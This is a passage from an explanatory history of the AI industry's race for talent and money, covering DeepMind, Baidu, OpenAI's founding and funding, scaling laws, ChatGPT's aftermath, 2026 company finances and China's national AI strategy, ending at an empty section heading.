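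The conditions of DeepMind's sale to Google turned out to be weaker than they looked. According to Metz and colleagues, the ethics board met in the summer of 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who took part. It appears never to have met again. Google did not publish a list of its members, and DeepMind repeatedly declined to give details to The Guardian. Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy in the same newspaper, saying that a committee on long-term risks should be done well rather than quickly. He added that he could not think of another small group that had set up a mechanism to oversee its own buyer. He was right that this was new, but Google could simply stop convening the board. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more legal independence, which Google refused in 2021. The ban on military work also depended on Google's willingness to keep it, and in 2025 Google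 dropped its company-wide pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Researchers wanted equipment as well as money and promises. In the spring of 2014, deep-learning researchers at Google asked for 40,000 graphics chips. Their managers balked and then spent $130 million on them, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, a review of Metz's book. The chips cost about three times what Google had paid for Hinton's company. They made Google a more attractive employer because no university could offer anything similar.

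### Baidu goes to California

After failing to recruit Hinton, Baidu looked for talent in Silicon Valley. In May 2014 it opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, a few miles from Google's headquarters, and appointed Andrew Ng of Stanford as chief scientist, in charge of research there and in Beijing. Ng had helped start Google's neural-network project and worked on the network that recognised cats. He brought in Adam Coates, who had worked with him at Stanford on training very large networks with a few machines full of graphics chips. Baidu promised the laboratory $300 million over five years, according to Fierce Wireless' *Baidu's Silicon Valley R&D center targets deep learning*.

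Journalists were already writing about a race when Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) called the appointment a new front in "Silicon Valley's latest arms race". *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research* (Davis, 2014), published in the state-owned China Daily, said Baidu had "doubled down" in the AI race. Both meant a race between companies. Although Baidu was a foreign competitor, nobody in Washington seems to have objected when it hired one of America's best-known AI researchers.

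The two countries' research was hard to separate in other ways too. Baidu's shares traded in New York, so its announcement of Ng's appointment included its Nasdaq ticker symbol (Baidu, 2014). Yu remembers his laboratory as one of Nvidia's largest customers for deep learning. The Sunnyvale staff published their work, including a 2015 paper on a speech-recognition system that handled both English and Mandarin. Its first named author was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Microsoft, in turn, employed researchers in Beijing, and a team of four Chinese researchers there won ImageNet in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57%. Their design, which let engineers train networks with more than a hundred layers, soon became standard in both countries.

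The competition was still real, and it could make people careless. In 2015 the ImageNet organisers barred Baidu from the contest for a year. Each team could test its program on the official server only twice a week, so that nobody could tune a program to the hidden answers. Baidu's team had used several accounts to run about 200 tests in six months, then announced a record that put it slightly ahead of Google. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

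### A reply to Google

By 2015 Google employed Hinton and Sutskever and owned DeepMind. This alarmed Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop Google from buying it. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, he told the jury that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had the same worry. His May 2015 email to Musk, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, also addressed recruitment by proposing that the nonprofit's staff receive "startup-like compensation". A month later he sent a fuller outline, which proposed a small initial team and a board of five. It also kept the researchers' financial rewards separate from what they built, so that nobody would gain by rushing a product out, as The Decoder's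 *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, for the board, according to Courthouse News, and Musk agreed to the whole outline.

In court, Musk gave a more personal explanation. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder and a close friend, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk testified that this insult is "the reason OpenAI exists," according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

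The dates make it hard to accept this as the whole story. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, after Musk had accepted Altman's outline. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places a very similar argument at a party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel may have shaped Musk's view of Google for years, but it did not set off the events of 2015. Musk also had a reason to stress his motives, since he was accusing Altman of betraying a charity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". The emails are better evidence because they predate any grounds for a lawsuit. In them, Google is the rival and hiring is the immediate problem.

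Musk told the court that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and had settled on an open-source nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a return, and open publication would keep any one company from having the technology to itself. These choices also helped with recruitment, because many researchers came from universities and wanted to publish. In January 2016 Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, wrote to the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it attracted recruits, but that as AI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied that he agreed.

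The founders were soon in a bidding war for researchers. In November 2015 Musk advised against announcing $100 million in funding, because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI instead announced $1 billion in pledges, of which Musk eventually gave $38 million. On launch day that December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone they had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told his colleagues to offer still more, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Sutskever's departure from Google also ended Musk's friendship with Page, who, Musk testified, never spoke to him again.

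AI researchers' pay was rarely public, but OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had to release its tax return for 2016. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, The New York Times reported in 2018, and he said he had turned down offers several times as large. DeepMind's accounts for the same year show staff costs of $138 million for 400 employees, or about $345,000 each. Attendance at NeurIPS grew to 8,008 by 2017, almost five times the 2012 figure, but companies were hiring faster than universities could train people.

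Altman and Musk tried to keep one company from dominating AI by creating another competitor. The Oxford model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could look sensible to the founders and still make everyone less safe. In the model, if Google is the only team, it can take every precaution because it has no rival, so the chance of disaster is zero. Staying out is worth 0 to a founder whose enmity towards Google is 1, meaning he considers a Google win as bad as a disaster. If Google feels the same way about him and neither team knows how capable it is, entering is worth 0.25 to him but raises the chance of disaster to 50%. A founder with no enmity would have no reason to enter.

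Musk's emails suggest an enmity close to 1. But Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also hiring in 2015, so OpenAI joined a competition that would have continued without it. In the model, each further team adds less danger than the second one did. The model also assumes that a lone team would be careful, while Musk had come away from his talks with Page believing the opposite.

OpenAI's policy of openness raised a separate problem. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that sharing research would spread the benefits of AI and make it less likely that one group monopolised them. But it would also shrink the front-runner's lead, which he hoped would allow it to go slowly. Altman and Musk had set up OpenAI to prevent such a lead.

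Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit arm, which OpenAI established in 2019. In 2023 he started a rival AI company, xAI. Altman testified that Musk had then tried to hire away OpenAI's staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk told the court the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people who wanted to make money from it, and that he later acknowledged xAI was a for-profit company.

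## Why did AI research come to need so much money, and what did that change?

In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing. For 2026 it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, more than six thousand times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Researchers had found that they could reliably improve a model by making it bigger and training it on more text, but that each improvement of the same size would cost about ten times as much as the last.

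### The scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu in Silicon Valley measured this pattern in models trained to translate, predict text, recognise images and transcribe speech. They started with a small slice of the training data, sometimes as little as 0.1%, and roughly doubled it each time. For each slice they looked for the best model size and counted that model's errors on examples it had not seen. The experiments used about 50 years' worth of computing time on graphics chips.

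In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error ∝ (amount of data)^β

The exponent β is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls as data is added. Theorists had predicted −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation, the exponent was about −0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data.

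Hestness and colleagues also found that a better design lowered a model's error but left the exponent unchanged. A better design therefore puts its inventor ahead, but further progress is as expensive as before, and a richer rival can copy the design and overtake them. They concluded that new designs depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company's managers could calculate in advance what more data and computation would achieve.

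Dario Amodei had seen a similar curve at Baidu, where his team's speech recognition improved steadily with more data. He moved to Google and then to OpenAI, where he guided the study that made scaling laws famous, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion word fragments. Performance depended on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute, and hardly at all on the network's shape.

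They measured a model's performance by its loss. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Provided that the developer chooses the best model size and has enough text, the average loss depends on compute, *C*, as follows:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Suppose that a tiny training run costs $1 and leaves a loss of 4. If the price of compute stays the same, the law gives these results:

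| Cost of the run | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| $10 | 3.57 | 2.8% |
| $100 | 3.18 | 4.2% |
| $1,000 | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| $1,000,000 | 2.00 | 13.5% |

The first 11% cut in the loss costs an extra $9, and the last such cut before the loss reaches 2 costs an extra $900,000. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The curve cannot continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it flattening.

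Spending ten times as much lowered the loss by only 11%, but lower loss often came with abilities that nobody had specifically trained for. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate sentences, answer questions and write simple computer code. Researchers could use the scaling law to predict the loss, but not which skills would come with it. Investors in a larger model could therefore be fairly sure that its loss would be lower, but they had to hope that this would make it useful.

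### Cheaper methods and larger bills

Developers soon learned to use compute better. The 2020 study implied that ten times the compute called for a model about five times as large, but less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected it, using a formula that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains:

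loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. DeepMind's researchers found that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model roughly three times as large and roughly three times as much text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

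A larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Developers could now improve a model by training it further on problems with checkable answers and by letting it compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, combines many tests in one index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some developers, most famously DeepSeek, also found much cheaper ways to train models.

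Companies used these savings to build better models and serve more customers, so total spending did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has improved only about 49% a year since 2023, so training costs have also grown, about 3.5-fold a year.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, had measured slower growth in training costs, of 2.4 times a year since 2016. They estimated that OpenAI used about $40 million worth of chips and energy to train GPT-4, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the training took. Buying the machines would have cost about $800 million, so a laboratory needed either a great deal of money or a partner with a very large data centre. They projected that the largest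 training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

The estimated cost of a single training run has since grown more slowly. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, roughly doubling each year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders now have less information on which to base estimates, because developers disclose little about their models. A single run is also a shrinking share of a developer's spending, which includes failed experiments, further training and answering customers' queries. Anthropic's compute and related infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

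### OpenAI finds an investor

Well before the 2020 study, OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed far more money. In August 2017, an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told his colleagues that it was time for OpenAI's next step. The founders had begun to estimate how much compute AGI might require, and found that it could cost billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit would receive only about $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. DeepMind, backed by Google, spent over $400 million in 2017.

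The founders agreed that autumn that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, the danger OpenAI had been set up to prevent. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, which Musk opposed. Early in 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board when the others refused. He wrote to them that December that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

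In March 2019 OpenAI created what it called a capped-profit company. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The cap was high enough to attract conventional investors, and it would limit their returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the resulting technology. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and much of its money came back to it as payment for compute. This arrangement continued as OpenAI grew. Leaked accounts for 2025, which capefearadvisors summarises in *Anthropic,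 Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, of which close to half were payments to Microsoft.

The deal gave a nonprofit's researchers a reason to make products. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. At the end of that year Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, partly because they disagreed with the company's leaders about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Its founders included Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, four of the ten researchers who wrote the 2020 scaling study.

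Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which had tried for more than three years to live on donations. They knew from their own measurements how much competing would cost, and they set up a company that could take investors' money from the start. It was a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million a year later.

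### ChatGPT and the "code red"

In November 2022 OpenAI had almost finished GPT-4, but its leaders worried that a rival might release a chatbot first. They told staff to turn an older, weaker model into a public chatbot, which took about two weeks, The New York Times reported in February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 as a free "research preview". A million people signed up within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January.

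Google already had the technology for such a product. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT (the T stands for "transformer"), and published it in 2017. They had also built a capable chatbot called LaMDA, but Google largely kept it from the public because it sometimes stated falsehoods or produced offensive text. Google also had more to lose than OpenAI, because advertising beside search results brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might give people less reason to search.

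In December Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams from other work to AI products, The New York Times reported. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily management in 2019, returned to review the plans. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and within a day of the press noticing, Alphabet's market value had fallen by about $100 billion. On February 7, Microsoft presented a search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In April Google merged its AI research group with DeepMind.

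Chinese companies reacted just as quickly. Baidu presented a chatbot called Ernie in March 2023 with a recorded demonstration instead of a live one, and its shares fell during the event.

Before ChatGPT, a company that waited a year to release a model lost little except some prestige. Afterward, it could lose customers who might not return. It would also miss out on revenue to help pay for its next model, and on data about how millions of people used the product and where it failed. Investors punished delay too, as they had punished Google's mistake. A company could still hold back a faulty product, but it now had to explain to shareholders why a competitor had released its own.

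The same pressure made researchers more secretive. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, leaves out the model's size, its training data and the compute used, and gives "the competitive landscape" as one of the reasons. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told his staff in February to publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Google had good reason to regret its earlier openness, because OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an idea that Google had published freely.

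Finally, mass use was expensive, because every ChatGPT user added to the bill for compute. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI. Later that year, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it up to $2 billion. Google was now funding a direct competitor that was also a large customer for its cloud.

### The money in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major frontier developer to sell shares to the public as an independent company. It had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Its Nasdaq listing raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself, according to Anthropic (2026). The Business Times reported in *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and was the largest stock-market debut on record. The headline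 figure excludes shares that the banks sold afterwards. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had set the previous record of $75 billion five months earlier.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. They all make chips or rent out computing power, so they profit when Anthropic spends more. If demand for AI disappoints, they could lose an important customer and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time.

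OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that OpenAI had sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected.

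OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to spend far more than they earn. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres exceeded $665 billion by July, Deutscher writes. Anthropic has committed $518 billion over the next decade, and must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Anthropic lost more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but it has since taken in $11.5 billion in a single quarter. If that growth continues, the commitments may be affordable. They also make it harder to slow down, because a developer that paused for safety reasons would still owe the money for its data centres.

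The largest spenders are four older technology companies, which build data centres for their own models and for customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures below come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow"). Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
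|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The total of $720–740 billion is about $80 billion higher than the same companies' plans in January. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing. Three of the richest companies in the world spent more than they took in that quarter, although one-off costs such as a European fine reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

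Chinese developers raise and earn much less than American ones. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each raised $500 million to $700 million. Moonshot AI plans to follow in early 2027, after reaching a valuation of $50 billion, Euronews reported in *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). It has also considered a simultaneous Shanghai listing, partly because it needs cash, Ruberry reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

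Like OpenAI, DeepSeek started with a patron and ended up needing outside investors, though it held out the longest. It first took their money in June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion, reportedly to keep researchers whom rival start-ups were trying to hire. It may list in Shanghai from the second quarter of 2027. One of the investors was a state-backed AI fund, which received votes and was free to sell, while the commercial investors accepted no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).

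### Could anyone else have paid?

OpenAI gave up the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board, but after the change it owned about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had filed his claims too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

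OpenAI defends its move away from a purely nonprofit structure mainly by arguing that only investors seeking a profit could have paid for frontier AI. It is right that donations would not have been enough. OpenAI had famous founders and some of the best researchers in the field, yet it collected only about an eighth of what its backers had pledged. Even Musk, who later sued OpenAI, had concluded that it needed billions a year.

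But governments can also spend billions. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, cost about $5 billion to build, and Frontier, a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy opened in 2022, cost about $600 million. The machines behind GPT-4 would have cost a comparable $800 million. So until about 2023, a rich country or group of countries could have afforded to build frontier models.

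One publicly supported project did build a large language model. In 2022 an international group of more than a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model was as large as GPT-3, and the group published it and described how they had made it. But it came two years after GPT-3 and did worse on many English-language tests. The grant of computing time was worth only about €3 million, so BLOOM is weak evidence of what a well-funded public project could have done, though supporters of private funding can point to the delay.

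The better argument for profit is that private investors move faster and take more risk. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI four months after OpenAI created a company to take investment, when that company had almost nothing to sell. Few parliaments would have risked that much on a program that predicted the next word. Governments could have afforded to fund these models, but they would probably have produced them later.

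Four American companies are spending far more on AI in 2026 than any public research programme, but their spending overstates what the research required. Much of it serves paying customers, and several companies are buying similar machines because none can let the others get ahead. A shared laboratory of the kind Hassabis wished for could have managed with one set of machines and bought them more slowly. Whether the delay would have been a loss depends on how much speed mattered.

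It would also have needed governments willing to share. The public AI programmes of the 1980s were national, and American officials justified theirs by pointing to Japan's. Public money might have prevented the race between companies but started the race between states sooner.

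## Why did China make AI a national strategy, and what does it want from it?

The Chinese government adopted a national AI strategy in July 2017, several years after Chinese internet companies started investing in the field. It wanted, and still wants, economic growth, better public services, social control, a stronger military and less dependence on foreign technology. Human-level AI is only a small part of its published plans, although some of China's leading developers say they are trying to build it.

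### Before the state moved

In November 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing under Kai-Fu Lee, who had studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The laboratory, later named Microsoft Research Asia, hired graduates of China's best universities and took in thousands of student interns, who could learn to do research at an international level without leaving the country. Many people from the laboratory later worked for Chinese companies. Wang Jian, one of its senior managers, built Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Zhang Yaqin, who succeeded Lee, became president of Baidu, and Tang Xiao'ou, who had led a research group, founded the image-recognition company SenseTime. Of the four researchers who won the ImageNet contest for Microsoft in 2015, one moved to Facebook in California within about a year and three joined or founded Chinese start-ups.

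The internet companies also had their own laboratories. Baidu opened its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, Alibaba followed with a data-science institute in 2014, and Tencent started an AI laboratory in April 2016. As Triolo and Goodrich (2018) write in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, these companies had put a lot of time and money into AI well before the government set targets.

In March 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose a "China Brain", a large state-backed computing platform that companies and researchers would share.

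### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that probably originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Go has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms, so a computer cannot win by checking them all. In May 2017 AlphaGo played the world's best player, 19-year-old Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen and won all three games.

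In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing, calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 and led to the creation of NASA. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 games and that the country caught AI fever overnight. He also notes that the government published its AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat, and that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than Americans did. Lee was well placed to see the excitement, but he also had a financial interest in it, because his fund invests in Chinese start-ups.

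The Chinese government began planning for AI before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In July 2015, eight months before the match, the State Council (China's cabinet) listed AI among eleven fields in its "Internet+" programme, which was meant to bring the internet into every industry. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016 to carry out that programme, as shown in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The government was also drafting its larger 2017 plan before AlphaGo played Ke in Wuzhen, as the science minister, Wan Gang, said in March of that year. A leaked instruction told Chinese websites not to stream the Wuzhen match live, so its audience was probably much smaller.

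AlphaGo may still have made the plan more important. AI was one of eleven items in 2015, and two years later it had its own national strategy. But the White House had also given officials a reason to hurry by publishing an American strategy for AI research in October 2016. The Chinese plan begins by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and noting that the major developed countries were already drawing up strategies.

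### The plan of July 2017

The State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. A full translation, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), gives these targets:

| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Size of the core AI industry | Size of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
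| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

One trillion yuan was about $150 billion at the time. These sums were the size the State Council wanted the industry to reach, not planned government spending. China's industry ministry estimated that the core AI industry reached about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target. However, the government decides what counts as the core industry, and the chatbot boom would have enlarged it without any plan.

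Economic growth was slowing and the population was ageing, and in the plan the State Council hoped that AI would raise productivity and help with medical care and pensions. It also wanted AI to monitor public opinion and predict unrest, and expected it to play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". It planned to give the armed forces AI for command decisions, war games and equipment, partly through closer cooperation with civilian companies. The State Council admitted that China lacked original theory and high-end chips and had too few top researchers. It invited foreign companies to open laboratories in China and encouraged Chinese companies to buy businesses abroad.

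AGI was not among these aims. The State Council wanted progress by 2020 in five kinds of AI: systems that learn from big data, systems that combine text with images and sound, swarm intelligence, combinations of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous machines. The list does not include large language models, and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind those models, only a month before the plan came out.

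The plan's principles include "market-dominant" development, meaning that companies should choose the technology and develop the products while the government provides guidance, money and rules. In practice, a national plan mainly signals the government's priorities. Ministries turn it into narrower plans with numerical targets. That December, the industry ministry issued a three-year plan, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, whose goals included software that could recognise spoken Chinese with 96% accuracy. Provinces and cities then compete to show that they are following the national plan, because local officials gain from pleasing Beijing, and companies gain from going where the subsidies are. In May 2018, for example, the city of Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan.

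This system can mobilise a lot of money without a central project, but it can also waste much of it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that local governments raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without considering demand or grid capacity. She cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States.

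### The "national team"

The central government came closest to choosing winners with what the press called the "national team". In November 2017 the science ministry made four companies responsible for a field each: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management systems, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies followed in 2019, including Huawei and Xiaomi. Each was to build an "open innovation platform", with data and software that smaller companies could use.

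A place on the team brought prestige and good relations with officials, but did not make these companies arms of the state. They kept competing with each other and selling whatever their customers wanted. The ministry also could not know which field would matter most. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance were never on the list, and the first two did not exist when the ministry drew it up. Alibaba was on it, but its present standing in AI comes from its Qwen language models, not its work on cities.

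### AI Plus

The State Council issued the next major strategy, its "AI Plus" opinions, in August 2025. By then ChatGPT had made language models the centre of the field, and Chinese developers had built good ones of their own. The State Council focused on getting people and companies to use AI, which specialists call diffusion.

China wants the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and aims to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council also wants a thriving open-source community (CSET, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial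 Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025) and more long-term investment from state and private funds (Geopolitechs, *China Releases AI Plus Policy*).

The State Council's 2030 target is a 90% penetration rate for AI devices and agents. It is often described as bringing AI into 90% of the economy, but the council did not define the rate so precisely. A factory with one AI camera on its production line and a factory that AI largely runs might both count. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that in late 2026 China's planning agency announced that AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80%. That figure measures industries rather than devices and agents, so it does not show that China is ahead of schedule. The number of projects is more informative. China has set up more than 30 national bases where compancan test uses of AI before adopting them, and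 the city of Chongqing has its own five-year AI plan, which emphasises robots and agents for particular industries.

Diffusion makes sense for a country with an enormous manufacturing sector and too few advanced chips. Yang Jianlei made this case in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), published in June 2026 in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical magazine. Yang argued that global competition was moving from model size to practical use, where China's factories, plentiful electricity and huge number of users gave it an advantage. He acknowledged that foreign suppliers still controlled the best training chips, but thought that this pressure could free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power. Yang was partly presenting a constraint as an advantage, though China had good economic reasons for diffusion before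 the chip shortage.

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati is more sceptical, writing that Beijing's plans contain "a lot of hype" and that its enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee success. It is easier for a government to make companies buy AI than to ensure that they benefit from it.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan says about general AI

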